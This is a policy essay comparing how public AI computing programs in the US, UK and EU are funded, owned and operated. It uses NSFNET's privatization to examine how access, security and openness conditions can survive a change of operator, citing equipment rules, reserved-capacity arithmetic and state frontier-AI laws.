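New York's Empire AI is already running. The state promised up to $275 million of the roughly $400 million in initial funding, and universities and private donors agreed to provide the rest. A nonprofit consortium of universities and research institutions runs it, and the machines are at the University at Buffalo, part of the state university system. Empire AI serves researchers at its member institutions, which include Columbia, Cornell and the City University of New York.

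A private body therefore legally controls Empire AI, but its members are mostly the institutions whose researchers use the computers. Those institutions would be the first to suffer if it sold too much computing time to outsiders. They have less reason to protect researchers at colleges that do not belong, so an openness condition would most help people outside the consortium.

### Britain and Europe

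Britain's AI Research Resource works more like a traditional supercomputer program. The government paid about £225 million for the program's largest machine, Isambard-AI, which the University of Bristol operates. It has 5,448 NVIDIA chips, four times as many as the five US university systems combined. The University of Cambridge runs a second machine, Dawn. Companies such as Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Dell and Intel helped build these computers, but public bodies decide who can use them.

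When the British government announced the program's expansion in 2023, it promised priority access for its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. This sets aside public computing for safety work, as NAIRR's first call did more loosely, but does not restrict what other users may do.

The European Union's AI Factories, which are supercomputers with support services for researchers and small companies, have the most complete written rules. EuroHPC, a joint body of the EU and participating countries, buys the machines together with the host country. It had chosen 19 sites by October 2025. For a new AI supercomputer, the EU pays up to half the cost, EuroHPC owns the machine, and a host, usually a public computing center, operates it.

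EU law requires an agreement between EuroHPC and each host. The host must keep the system secure and protect users' data and trade secrets. It must also send EuroHPC a yearly audit report with data on who received computing time. NSF had no comparable accounts from ANS when Cook asked for them in 1993.

The law also lets EuroHPC transfer a machine to its host, sell it or shut it down after at least five years. A host that takes over a machine must pay for its remaining value. This is the clearest rule on ownership among the current programs. Its practical importance is limited because AI chips go out of date quickly, and a five-year-old machine may be worth little.

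Companies, by contrast, would largely finance and run Europe's planned gigafactories, with the public as a minority investor. The European Commission wants up to five of them, each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips. Under its July 2025 proposal, the EU would pay up to 17 percent of the cost of the computing equipment, the countries involved would at least match that, and private investors would provide most of the rest. European governments would have to secure computing time and any safety duties in the initial agreement, because they would not own the machines and could not rely on a threat to withdraw most of the money later.

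### Where companies really are the operators

NAIRR uses private resources without handing the program to a private operator. Two public universities lead its operations center, other universities run most of the government-funded machines, and federal officials set the overall policy. Companies operate only their own clouds. NAIRR gets some of this cloud capacity as donations and pays for some through CloudBank. If Microsoft left, NAIRR would lose Azure credits but keep its website, application process and other machines.

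Empire AI is private only in its legal form. Private companies would have a much fuller role in operating the gigafactories and any Genesis machine that a company both supplied and ran. Public users would then depend on the same company for the building or the hardware, the daily service and their share of computing hours.

The table separates NAIRR's government-funded machines from its donated cloud computing because the name "NAIRR" covers both. It leaves out CloudBank, where the government pays but cloud companies own and run the machines.

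| Program | Who pays | Who owns the machines | Who operates them | Who decides access | Most concrete condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR, government-funded machines | Federal agencies | Mostly universities | Mostly universities | Reviewers and a matching committee | Researchers must publish results |
| NAIRR, donated clouds | The companies | The companies | The companies | The same committee, with the company's practical consent | Researchers must publish results |
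| Genesis Mission, shared machines | Companies and the Energy Department | Companies supply them; title not announced | Laboratories host them; division of work not announced | The department and the companies, each for a share | Federal security standards |
| CalCompute, planned | California, possibly with donors | Not named; the University of California is preferred | To be recommended | To be recommended | The platform must be "fully owned and hosted" |
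| Empire AI | New York State, universities and donors | The consortium | The consortium, at a state university | The consortium and its members | Use by member institutions |
| UK AI Research Resource | The British government | Host universities | Host universities | Public bodies | Priority for the AI Security Institute |
| EU AI Factories, new machines | The EU and host countries | EuroHPC | Hosts, usually public centers | EuroHPC and host countries, each for a share | Yearly audit of computing time |
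| EU gigafactories, planned | Mostly private investors | Mostly private consortia | Private consortia | Investors and public bodies, each for a share | To be settled in each agreement |

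## Does the argument from NSFNET to AI compute hold?

Anyone who treats NSFNET as a warning about public AI compute is relying on an argument like this one:

1. NSFNET carried public conditions.
2. The conditions lapsed as private companies took over the network.
3. They lapsed because of identifiable features of the government's arrangement with those companies.
4. Public AI compute shares those features.
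5. So the conditions on public AI compute are likely to lapse too.

This is an argument by analogy, so its conclusion would be only probable even if all four premises were true. AI compute might have some other feature that protects its conditions.

### Which conditions lapsed

NSFNET came with public conditions, but few concerned safety, and the managers of the access points were the only private operators that ever had a security duty. NSFNET is therefore weak evidence about whether a private operator would comply with a serious safety condition, and better evidence that a government can privatize important infrastructure without imposing one.

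| Condition or expectation | What happened to it | Did it lapse through private operation? |
|---|---|---|
| Use for research and education only | NSF loosened it, and Congress changed the law behind it | No, the government ended it on purpose |
| No advertising, and open research by companies | Both rules ended with the backbone | Partly; no one seems to have decided to drop them |
| ANS's duties on costs and spending | NSF could not show that ANS had met them | Probably, while NSF was still paying |
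| TCP/IP | Networks still use it | No |
| Fair terms between networks | NSF never made a rule | No, there was no rule to lapse |
| Security standards at access points | NSF lost its power to enforce them when it stopped sponsoring the access points | Yes, though the duty was weak |

The argument is strongest for ANS's duties on costs and spending. NSF wanted these duties but did not check whether ANS met them, even though NSF was still paying for the network, as governments are for most public AI compute. The ban on commercial use is the best-known condition, but it supports the argument least because the government had decided to end it.

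### Kesan and Shah's three causes

Kesan and Shah looked for common causes of the problems in privatizing the backbone and the domain name system. They blame unfair procedure, poor management of competition, and neglect of the internet's technical design, which they call "Code". The term comes from legal scholars such as Lawrence Lessig, who argued that hardware and software can control behavior much as law does. Kesan and Shah mainly wanted to explain why competition was weak, so these explanations need to be tested against the lost conditions.

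They call the procedure unfair because the government made important decisions without announcing them, asking for comments or treating companies equally. This explains much of what went wrong with ANS, because its competitors could not ask whether it was meeting terms they had not seen. But NSF consulted widely on the 1993 design, which let critics point out that it did not require networks to exchange traffic, and NSF still did not add the requirement.

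Kesan and Shah object that the government gave its existing contractors valuable rights without inviting bids. They also criticize its use of cooperative agreements. Procurement law does not cover these agreements, so an agency can accept looser terms, and the recipient can receive the rights to inventions. In their view, NSF's agreements did not address commercial use, so NSF was "caught off guard" when its contractors began to charge customers.

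That criticism is fair for the backbone but less so for domain names. The 1993 agreement with Network Solutions restricted fees, but NSF loosened the restriction two years later, so better initial drafting would not have helped.

Kesan and Shah argue that NSF expected a new technical design, with several backbones and places to connect them, to create competition without supporting rules. This helps explain the later disputes over interconnection. But technical design also preserved TCP/IP, the condition that lasted best.

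The end of the commercial ban was deliberate, and none of these causes explains it. *Internet Ascendant, Part 2* (2020), a history of the period, describes Wolff's view that NSF should create the first demand for commercial networks and then withdraw, because a government body should not compete with viable businesses.

If NSF had followed all of Kesan and Shah's recommendations, it would have published ANS's terms, let PSI and UUNET sell access on the same terms, and required large networks to interconnect fairly. The commercial ban would still have ended, perhaps sooner, because more companies would have been selling access. ANS would have been more likely to fulfill its duties, since competitors with the same duties would have had a reason to complain if it ignored them.

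Kesan and Shah also give too little weight to a simpler cause. Many of NSF's conditions applied only to a facility or a payment that was going to end. Fair procedure could not have kept the advertising ban in force on a backbone that no longer existed. Features of the arrangement therefore explain why NSF lost the terms it wanted but did not check, and the terms that covered only the backbone, but not why the rule the government meant to remove was lost.

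### Did the privatization succeed?

The loss of NSFNET's conditions is not much of a warning if the network did better without them. In *Commercialization of the Internet* (2000), the economist Shane Greenstein makes a careful case that commercialization succeeded. He asks why selling internet access went so well when technologies developed under government management often struggle in the market. The supersonic airliner, for example, met its engineering targets but could cover its operating costs on only a few routes.

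Internet access was much easier to turn into a business. A university already had modems, a server and a connection to the backbone, and an entrepreneur could copy this setup and add little more than billing software. The business could work on a small scale, so thousands of companies entered, many serving one city or region. By 1997 the industry was worth between $3 billion and $5 billion. Greenstein adds that NSF "was lucky" in its timing, because the World Wide Web was taking off just as the network opened to business.

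Greenstein (2011), in *Nurturing the Accumulation of Innovations*, also gives a good deal of credit to the earlier, government-funded period, when the Defense Department let researchers in many places work for years on ideas with no obvious market and share their improvements. But government sponsorship cut some exploration short, and companies later tried uses that the agencies had no reason to pursue.

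Milton Mueller, who writes on internet governance, is more enthusiastic about the handover. In *How Privatization and Competition Freed the Web*, a review of a later book by Greenstein, Mueller (2016) counts knowing when to give up the backbone among NSF's greatest successes. He stresses the value of decentralized decisions, which let many companies try different services and business models.

In his review, Mueller also credits Greenstein with a strong case that regulation of the local telephone monopolies was critical to the rise of internet providers. As common carriers, the telephone companies had to serve all customers on fair terms, including new providers whose subscribers dialed in over telephone lines. The commercial internet therefore owed part of its success to a legal requirement that private companies keep their networks open, which is a point in favor of public conditions.

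The lawyer Brett Frischmann takes a middle position in *Privatization and Commercialization of the Internet Infrastructure* (2001). He asks what justified bringing the market into a government service, whereas economists usually ask what justifies government intervention in a market. His main answer is congestion. Each upgrade cost more than the last, so it made sense to add private money to NSF's. But a shortage of money justifies only enough private involvement to cover it. NSF's main aims were still to connect researchers and advance networking, so complete privatization seemed to Frischmann "to have gone too far".

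Frischmann also expected the market to supply too little network capacity in the long run. A researcher who shares medical data online helps many people who pay nothing for it, so the connection is worth more to society than the researcher budgets for it. The same reasoning applies to AI compute, because a team that publishes a way to detect malicious code written by AI captures very little of the benefit.

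The writer Ben Tarnoff is the most critical of the four. In an interview with Hendrix (2022), in *Internet for the People*, Tarnoff accepts that privatization "was the plan all along" but objects to its speed and completeness. Telephone companies presented full private control as the only way to bring the internet to the public. Tarnoff calls this a false choice, citing Senator Inouye's plan to reserve capacity for public uses. He also doubts that more competition would have helped. Facebook built its system to maximize users' engagement while it was a small company fighting for market share, so he sees no reason to expect better behavior from a dozen companies like it.

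Tarnoff's evidence about the physical network is less convincing. In another interview, Serpe's *Ben Tarnoff on Building an Internet for the People*, he points out that four companies have 76 percent of American internet subscriptions. But these companies own the cables and telephone lines into people's homes, which were never part of NSFNET. Tarnoff himself attributes some of the concentration to later decisions, particularly by the FCC under President George W. Bush.

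Greenstein and Mueller are right about ordinary users, who got access faster than almost anyone had predicted. Frischmann's doubts apply more to researchers, whose universities were dissatisfied enough with the commercial networks to form Internet2. Because most public AI compute is for researchers, the commercial internet's success is not a strong reason to worry less about losing its conditions.

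### Where AI compute differs

Today's AI programs share some of the features that weakened NSFNET's conditions. NSF is using a cooperative agreement for NAIRR's operations center, as it did for NSFNET. NAIRR also relies partly on gifts, and an agency may be reluctant to impose strict terms on a donor. But no company has a position in NAIRR like the one ANS had on the backbone, and the government has not announced a plan to hand the program over.

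The political climate is different too. NSFNET's handover came when governments of many kinds favored privatization. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) describes the new public programs as a step away from that approach. This shift makes a planned government exit less likely for now.

A more basic difference is that computers are harder to share than network lines. Frischmann calls the internet "sometimes rivalrous" because one person's use interferes with another's only at busy times. When one job uses an AI chip's full capacity, nobody else can use the chip. Suppose a company runs 1,000 chips and owes the public 20 percent of their time. That is about 1.75 million chip-hours a year, worth $3.5 million at $2 an hour. ANS lost little by carrying researchers' packets when the lines had room, but this company would give up a possible sale with each chip-hour it provided.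 It would therefore have more reason to delay the public share or define it narrowly.

A shortfall in chip-hours is much easier to prove than an error in calculating average cost. The operator also knows whose job is running and can require an approved proposal before it starts. NSF had no such check on the packets that crossed its backbone. Exclusive use therefore makes a condition easier to enforce, although it also increases the temptation to break it.

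The argument is weaker where it relies on network effects, the advantage that large networks have over small ones. A chemist's simulation runs equally well whether or not the computer connects to other clusters. The lack of an interconnection rule, which Kesan and Shah consider very important, therefore has no close parallel in AI compute.

Software can still make researchers dependent on one supplier. A team that has written its programs for one company's chips or cloud tools may have to rewrite some of them before it can switch. On NSFNET, TCP/IP largely prevented this, since a regional network could change carriers without changing its basic software. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on countries' control over AI, proposes that public computing programs require "workload portability", so that users can take their work elsewhere. Without such a rule, an operator could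 let its service or conditions get worse and still keep its users.

AI chips also age faster than fiber. Abraham (2020), in *A Series of Tubes*, argues for public ownership of internet lines and notes that the same glass fiber can carry more data as lasers improve. AI chips lose much of their value within a few years, so a government that lets a company keep old machines gives up little, and it can set new terms each time it buys new ones.

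But this contrast is smaller than it looks, because ANS leased its lines and the backbone's switches went out of date about as quickly as AI chips do. When NSF moved the backbone from T1 to T3, it could have set strict new terms, but it gave ANS the right to sell access instead. When hardware ages quickly, a government can also end a program by not replacing the machines, so ownership matters less and steady funding matters more.

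NSFNET was also ahead of its market, while public AI compute is far behind. NSF could offer companies access to hundreds of colleges that they could not easily reach otherwise. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes academic and other public-interest users as having orders of magnitude less computing than the leading developers. A company that dislikes a government's safety rule can usually turn down the work and sell its capacity to someone else. This weakens the government's bargaining position, which supports the argument. But it also means a company has less to gain by taking control of a public program, so a windfall like the one Network Solutions received is less likely.

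Schneier (2024) writes in *Trust Issues* that AI has already "reached the same endpoint as the internet", because corporations dominate it. If so, governments have less to privatize, and the greater danger is that they will stop paying for researchers' computing. Companies already rent out AI chips, so a government looking for savings could tell researchers to rent from them, as NSF sent the backbone's users to commercial providers in 1995. Researchers with enough money could still get computing, but companies alone would set the conditions.

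The comparison therefore holds best where an agency pays for a service and accepts promises about it without checking them. It is much weaker as a prediction that AI programs will follow NSFNET's whole path from public facility to private industry.

### The railroad analogy

American railroads are another possible precedent. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested a government guarantee could help finance AI infrastructure, then softened the remark after criticism. Tom Wheeler, a former FCC chairman, responded in *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (Brookings, 2025).

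Wheeler describes how Congress supported private railroads from 1862 with 30-year loans and alternating sections of public land along their routes. In return, the government got low rates for its own freight and passengers. Farmers in towns with a single railroad had no such protection. Shipping a load a short distance to market could cost them twice as much as shipping the same weight farther on a route with competing railroads. Congress did not create a regulator to stop railroads from giving some customers an "undue or unreasonable preference" until 1887.

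NSF's terms for ANS likewise protected the service NSF was buying but not ANS's competitors. Both cases suggest that the recipient of a subsidy should have duties to others besides the government.

The analogy has a flaw, however. Wheeler lists computing capacity among the "non-rivalrous" goods that people can share without using them up. That is true of an algorithm or a data file, but not of a chip. Equal treatment, the main remedy for the railroads, does not settle who goes first when there are too few chips for everyone. A public computing program also needs a rule for deciding whose work matters most.

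In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Glenn Lockwood (2024), who has worked in government supercomputing and the AI infrastructure business, objects to a similar analogy between AI and railroads that carried coal. Lockwood argues that railroads and coal were each useful to many industries, while a data center is useless without chips and the chips are useless without models. This objection is weaker, since one data center can serve many companies' models and a good deal of scientific work.

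The railroad analogy fits subsidies for private data centers better than it fits NAIRR. Wheeler cites a McKinsey estimate that spending on AI data centers in the United States will reach about $2 trillion by 2030. The NAIRR task force's plan, which Congress never funded, would have cost about 0.1 percent of that. A federal loan guarantee for private builders could involve far more public money, and the builders would own the data centers.

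Some writers want the public to share in the results as well. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that public computing may bring too little economic return if it only lowers companies' research costs and leaves them owning every discovery. It proposes software contracts to automatically send part of the licensing royalties back to the public computers. ANS's infrastructure pool was a similar idea and seems to have collected very little. Even with automatic payment, the main difficulty would still be agreeing on how much a company owes, since a drug might depend on both a week of public computing and ten years of private laboratory work.

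### Should governments run the machines themselves?

If private operation puts conditions at risk, governments could run the computers themselves. Sitaraman and Pascal (2024), in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, propose that the US government own and operate its own cloud computing, data and models, and regulate private AI companies like public utilities. They argue that in-house experts would help the government judge contractors' offers better, and that a public system would protect it from a company that withheld service over a political disagreement. They also want publicly accountable staff, rather than companies' employees, to be the first to deal with a dangerous model.

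Others have more modest aims. *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI* (Schneier, 2024) calls for a public option to counterbalance corporate AI, not replace it. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) points out that publishing an AI model does not give people the computers they need to run it. *The Case for Public AI Infrastructure* favors having the government build things over having it tell developers what to do, and it also supports publicly accessible computing for AI research.

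The dispute over domain name fees adds a legal argument for public operation. A federal agency must follow laws on pricing, public records and public comment, but its contractor might not have to.

Lockwood considers the proposal for a full public system unrealistic. The government cannot hire leading AI engineers cheaply by appealing to their sense of mission, and duplicating the industry's data centers and models would be enormously expensive. The Energy Department and NSF already provide national supercomputers with extensive help from contractors. Lockwood concludes from this that the government can serve the public without owning every part of the system.

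Most of these objections concern the cost of competing with the leading AI companies. They are less persuasive against publicly operated research computers, which universities in San Diego, Texas and Bristol already run. Lockwood also asked when a major technology company had ever withheld an important service because of a dispute with the government. But service can stop for more ordinary reasons, as it did when NAIRR's cloud resources were paused.

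Lockwood's point about staff is serious for smaller institutions. A 2026 presentation from the National Research Platform, a shared computing system for American colleges, estimates that fewer than 200 of 3,580 nonprofit colleges are large enough to afford their own specialists in system administration, security and user support. The presentation proposes that colleges own their AI hardware and a central team operate it. This would save money and keep ownership with the colleges, but up to 1,000 of them might then depend on one operator's rules.

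Supporters of public AI sometimes cite the internet as a precedent. Harvard's Ash Center mentions ARPANET, the Defense Department network that preceded NSFNET. ARPANET is good evidence for public funding but not for public operation, because a private research contractor, Bolt Beranek and Newman, ran it in its early years.

NSFNET also does not show that a public operator would have kept the conditions. NSF was a public agency, and its officials let ANS sell access without outside review. A public operator has less reason to sell researchers' computing time, but it can still neglect a rule or run short of money. Public operation would help most where the operator's wish to earn more from the machines is the main threat to a condition.

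### How much one case can prove

NSFNET shows that a government can pay a private operator for years and meet with it regularly without knowing whether the operator is keeping its promises, though one case is not enough to tell how often this happens.

Kesan and Shah found the same causes behind the problems with the backbone and with domain names, and they draw the stronger conclusion that these are general problems that will recur in future privatizations. But both cases involved NSF, cooperative agreements and the same few years, so they are closer to one case than to two independent ones. NSF also had a cooperative agreement with the private operator of the San Diego supercomputer center, and it handled that one much better.

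Relying on NSFNET probably makes the risk look larger than it is. People study it because the internet became so important and because the dispute over ANS reached Congress. Contractors that meet their obligations attract less attention. Estimating the risk properly would require selecting publicly funded, privately run facilities, including laboratories and telescopes as well as computers, without knowing how they turned out, and then counting how many met their conditions.

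The same caution applies to the case for privatization. Greenstein attributes the internet's success to NSF opening its network just as the Web was creating huge demand for it, and to new companies being able to enter the business cheaply. A government that privatized AI computing could not count on either advantage, which is a reason not to expect the same result.

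## How a condition can outlast a change of operator

Many of NSFNET's conditions ended because NSF had attached them to a backbone or a payment that was going to end. A government that wants a condition on AI computing to last longer has to choose carefully what it attaches the condition to.

Suppose a US agency signs a cooperative agreement with a company to buy and run 10,000 accelerators (chips built for AI work). The company must reserve 20 percent of them for researchers, keep the site secure, and let researchers publish their results. A few years later, the company hires a subcontractor to run the chips, and eventually the company sells them. The table compares seven places where the agency or a legislature could have put the company's duties.

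| Where the condition is | Who can enforce it | What removes it | What it costs the company | Does it bind a successor, subcontractor or buyer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating agreement | The funding agency | Expiry, amendment or termination | The duty itself, plus reporting | Only if each of them accepts it |
| Statute about the facility | The official or agency it names | Repeal, or a lack of money to carry it out | The same, with less room to renegotiate | Yes, if it covers whoever runs the facility |
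| Public title to the machines | The government, as owner | Sale or obsolescence | Freedom to sell the machines or borrow against them | Yes, but only for those machines |
| Reserved share of capacity | The public body entitled to the hours | Expiry, or growth that the share does not cover | Sales it could have made | Only if the terms of the sale include it |
| License on outputs | Whoever holds the rights | New versions under different terms | Little, unless it owns the outputs | Yes, for copies already released |
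| Technical access controls | Whoever holds the administrator's keys | A change of settings or software | Setup and some flexibility | Only if someone else keeps the keys |
| General law on AI developers | Usually a state attorney general | Repeal, or a federal law that overrides it | Compliance, which its large rivals also pay for | Yes, if they meet the law's definition |

### Subcontractors and buyers

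An operating agreement is the easiest place to write a detailed condition, but it binds only those who sign it. If a subcontractor left the site insecure, the agency could penalize the company that signed but usually could not act against the subcontractor directly. NSF was in a similar position when ANS ran the backbone, because NSF's agreement was with Merit. The agency can avoid this by requiring the company to put the same duties in every subcontract, along with the agency's right to inspect the subcontractor's records.

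A buyer that takes over a whole company also takes over its agreements, which is how the .com agreement survived the sale of Network Solutions. But a buyer that takes only the machines normally owes nothing under the seller's agreement unless it accepts those duties. The agency therefore needs a clause that forbids any sale without its consent, which it should give only if the buyer accepts the same conditions.

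The condition also needs to bind lenders. In the railroad case Brookings describes, companies borrowed from the government and then issued private bonds secured by the same assets. If our company borrowed against its chips and went bankrupt, the lender could seize them and might owe researchers nothing. Before approving the loan, the agency could ask the lender to agree in writing to honor the reserved share.

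A statute can avoid much of this by placing the duty on whoever runs the facility, but it still needs an identifiable operator and funding. The 1991 Act's copyright clauses stayed in the US Code for decades with no clear operator to obey them, and California's provision for CalCompute takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

### Ending the award

An agency's strongest threat is to end the award, and federal agencies have gained more freedom to do so. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Uniform Grants Regulation* (2026), federal guidance from 2013 let an agency end an award on its own only if the recipient had broken the terms. Revisions in 2020 and 2024 also let agencies end awards that no longer served the program's goals or the agency's priorities. NSF's standard grant conditions have included such a power since at least November 2020.

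In May 2026 the White House budget office (OMB) and 41 agencies proposed going further. Greenberg Traurig's *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements* quotes the proposed wording, which would let an agency end an award whenever that was "in the interest of the Federal agency". Another law firm's analysis, *OMB Calls for More Agency Discretion*, explains that OMB modeled the change on the government's power to end procurement contracts for its own convenience.

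OMB could also change the rules for recipients directly, without waiting for each agency to issue its own regulation. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 1990 law OMB relies on does not expressly give it power over organizations outside the executive branch. Congress has barred OMB from finalizing the proposal through December 11, 2026. In November, *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026), an appeal from the biologists' organization AIBS, urged scientists to lobby for an extension.

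A broad power to end awards makes the agency's threats more credible, since it would not have to prove that the company had broken a rule. But it also makes the conditions less durable. A new administration with different priorities could end our company's award, and the duties that existed only in the agreement would normally end too. The company would still have a working site but would no longer have to give researchers time on it.

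The agreement can partly prevent this by specifying which duties continue after termination. For example, researchers could keep their hours for another year, at a price fixed in advance, while they moved their work elsewhere. The company would probably accept this more readily if the agency set the money aside at the start.

### Who owns the machines

Under the standard federal rule on equipment, *§ 200.313* of the Code of Federal Regulations, the recipient of an award owns the equipment it buys with the money, but usually on conditions. It must use the equipment for the original project as long as the project needs it, even if the federal award stops paying for the project. If the agency applied this rule to our company, the company would have to keep using the chips for the project after the funding ended, as long as the project needed them. NSF's acceptable-use policy for the backbone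 had no clause extending a duty past the funding in this way.

The rule also covers several other problems that arose with ANS. The recipient must get approval before it sells the equipment or borrows against it. It can let outsiders use the equipment if this does not interfere with the original purpose, but it generally cannot charge them less than a private company would for a similar service. This pricing restriction limits unfair competition from a subsidized operator, though it does not require the operator to serve its competitors. The rule also binds subrecipients, which are organizations that carry out part of the funded project, but it does not mention contractors that only sell a service to the recipient.

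The rule does less to protect researchers once the equipment is sold. Suppose the agency paid 60 percent of a server's cost, and the company later sells it, with permission, for $100,000. The company generally owes the government $60,000, but the buyer does not have to let researchers use the server. If the server is worth $10,000 or less, the company owes nothing. AI hardware loses value quickly, so a machine that is still useful to students could fall below that limit.

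The rule also lets a recipient transfer the equipment to the government or to another eligible organization and be paid for its own share of the value. This could help a new operator take over, but this option applies only when neither the original project nor other federally supported work needs the equipment. The agreement should therefore provide for a change of operator while researchers are still using the chips.

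Other agencies have similar rules. The Energy Department's rule, *§ 910.360 Real property and equipment* in the eCFR, makes title subject to all the terms of the award, so the department can add its own conditions. The rule also generally requires written approval before a recipient uses federal money to buy equipment costing $5,000 or more per unit.

All these rules cover equipment bought with the award. They would not apply to donated cloud time, since the government buys no equipment in that case, or to chips the company later added with its own money. Even machines the government owns outright need replacing. The NAIRR Task Force planned for each set of computing resources to last six years, so a condition tied only to the machines would end when they were replaced unless the government wrote it into the next purchase.

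### How a 20 percent share becomes 1.5 percent

At first, researchers get 2,000 of the site's 10,000 chips. If the company then adds 30,000 chips outside the agreement, the researchers still have 2,000, but their share of the site falls from 20 percent to 5 percent.

If each new chip is four times as fast as an original one, the new chips do the work of 120,000 original chips. The site then has the capacity of 130,000 original chips, and the researchers' 2,000 make up about 1.5 percent of it. The company has not broken the agreement, because it still reserves 20 percent of the chips the agreement covers.

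The result depends on what the 20 percent is a percentage of. The table shows four possible bases after the expansion. The last column shows what the company could have earned by selling the researchers' time, if an hour is worth $2 on an original chip and $8 on a new one.

| Base for the 20 percent | What researchers get | Share of the site's capacity | Value per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original 10,000 chips | 2,000 original chips | 1.5% | $35 million |
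| All 40,000 chips, with the company choosing which | 8,000 original chips | 6.2% | $140 million |
| Each type of chip | 2,000 original and 6,000 new chips | 20% | $456 million |
| Total capacity | Any mix equal to 26,000 original chips, such as 6,500 new ones | 20% | $456 million |

If the condition counts all the chips at the site together, the company can meet the 20 percent share with old chips alone, leaving researchers with less than a third of the capacity they would get from 20 percent of the site's computing power. Counting each type of chip separately prevents this. It also protects researchers when the company retires the original chips, because a share of "the original 10,000" would then give them nothing.

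The 2,000 chips may still be enough if the agency's aim was to give a certain number of students time on a computer, since the expansion has not reduced that time. But if it wanted researchers to be able to study the most advanced models, a fixed number of aging chips will not be enough for long. The agreement should state the purpose of the share so that the agency can tell later whether it is working.

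The company could fairly object to giving up 20 percent of chips it paid for itself. The agency's case is stronger if the expansion depends on something public, such as land, a power connection or the original buildings. A compromise would be to reserve 5 percent of the new chips, or 1,500. Together with the original 2,000, they would give researchers about 6 percent of the site's capacity, at a cost to the company of about $140 million a year in lost sales.

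The company could also avoid an obligation to provide a share of "the site" by having a sister company build next door. State laws on AI developers address a similar problem by combining a company's revenue with that of its affiliates, meaning companies that control it, that it controls, or that are under common control with it. An agreement could count chips the same way. It should also give the agency access to usage records, because whoever calculates the total from which the share is taken has a good deal of control over the result. ANS's infrastructure pool had the same weakness because it was a share of whatever surplus remained after the company's costs.

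### Access controls and licenses

Technical controls can enforce some conditions automatically. For the open part of NAIRR, the NAIRR Task Force proposed running a single login and a system for allocating time through the Operating Entity rather than through each supplier. A supplier that sold its machines could not have used that system to give researchers' hours to its own customers. A separate public body could apply similar controls at our company's site by holding the keys to the accounts and the job-scheduling software.

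If the company held those keys, a buyer would get them along with the machines and could quickly change the settings. Even a separate keyholder could not make the company supply computing time, because the company could disconnect the chips. Access controls are therefore better at keeping unauthorized users out than at guaranteeing access, so a reserved share must also be required by a contract or law.

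Network effects kept carriers on TCP/IP, but a computing site that closed its public accounts could go on serving its paying customers.

A license on outputs still applies after the project has left the site. If researchers release a model under an irrevocable open license, a company that later buys the rights cannot withdraw permission for copies already in use, though it can release the next version on stricter terms. The license also does not help researchers who have not yet had computing time, so it can preserve a public program's outputs but not the program itself.

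### When openness and security conflict

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model and often retrain it to remove its safeguards. An agreement would contradict itself if it required researchers to publish their weights and also required the operator to protect all weights from copying.

In its law on advanced AI, California asks large developers how they secure "unreleased" weights from unauthorized changes or transfers. The word "unreleased" avoids a direct contradiction between securing weights and publishing them, since a developer can keep a model secure during training and then choose to publish it. It does not settle the harder decision of whether to publish, which is practically irreversible.

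Under NAIRR's rule that results must be open, the Louisiana project on hidden malicious code might publish its paper, its measurements and a way to detect the code, and share the altered model only with researchers who have a good reason to test it. Other scientists could check most of the work, though not all of it as easily. The NAIRR Task Force recommended the Five Safes framework, which covers projects, people, settings, data and outputs. Reviewing outputs matters here because a project with a harmless purpose can still produce a dangerous model.

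Someone other than the operator should make the final decision about whether to release a public model. An operator that sells its own models might claim that a competing public model was too dangerous to release, and it might sometimes be right. An independent panel could hear the operator's evidence, and the agreement could require publication unless the panel found a specific danger by a set deadline. The panel's members would need enough expertise to disagree with the operator.

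Private operators have their own reasons to keep a site secure. Customers will leave if thieves steal their models, and the company may keep its own models there. A buyer would have the same reasons, so basic security would probably survive a sale without a public condition. Open access is different, because the company cannot sell the hours it gives researchers for free.

The company wants to stop intruders from stealing from the site, but it has less reason to check whether a paying customer is using the site to harm someone else. It may also prefer to keep an embarrassing incident quiet. Without an outside rule, it is therefore more likely to stop reviewing risky projects and reporting incidents than to stop using locks and passwords.

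Security and access conditions should also differ in what they cover. An agency may reasonably limit the reserved share to the chips it helped pay for. But if the public and private chips share a network and staff, an intruder could get in through either set, so the security duty should cover the whole site. Otherwise it would apply to only a quarter of the chips after the expansion.

### Three state laws on AI developers

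General law does not depend on an operating agreement. California (*SB 53*, 2025), New York (the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) and Illinois (the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) have passed similar laws on developers of the most advanced AI models.

All three laws apply to "frontier developers", which have trained or started training a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and secure their unreleased weights. The laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving, for example, a weapon of mass destruction or a model that escapes human control.

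| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027; risk plans and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| New filing when a model changes owner | No | Yes | Yes |
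| Exemption for academic research | No | Yes, for colleges in the state | No |

These duties apply to a developer whether it uses its own data center, rents cloud computing or works at a public site. If our company trained such a model, ending its agreement with the agency would not remove them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, because leading developers operate in those states and across the country.

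The Illinois audit requirement is the most useful clause to copy into a computing agreement. The auditor must have access to all the materials it reasonably needs. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on its findings. The developer must publish a redacted version of the report. If NSF had required an audit like this of ANS, it would have had a report to give Cook in 1993 instead of suggesting that he ask the company.

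But the laws don't cover most of what happens at a public computing site. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that in New York, a company that only hosts models developed by others is not a frontier developer. If our company rented out its chips and trained no models, it would have no duties under these laws, even if a customer used the chips to do something dangerous.

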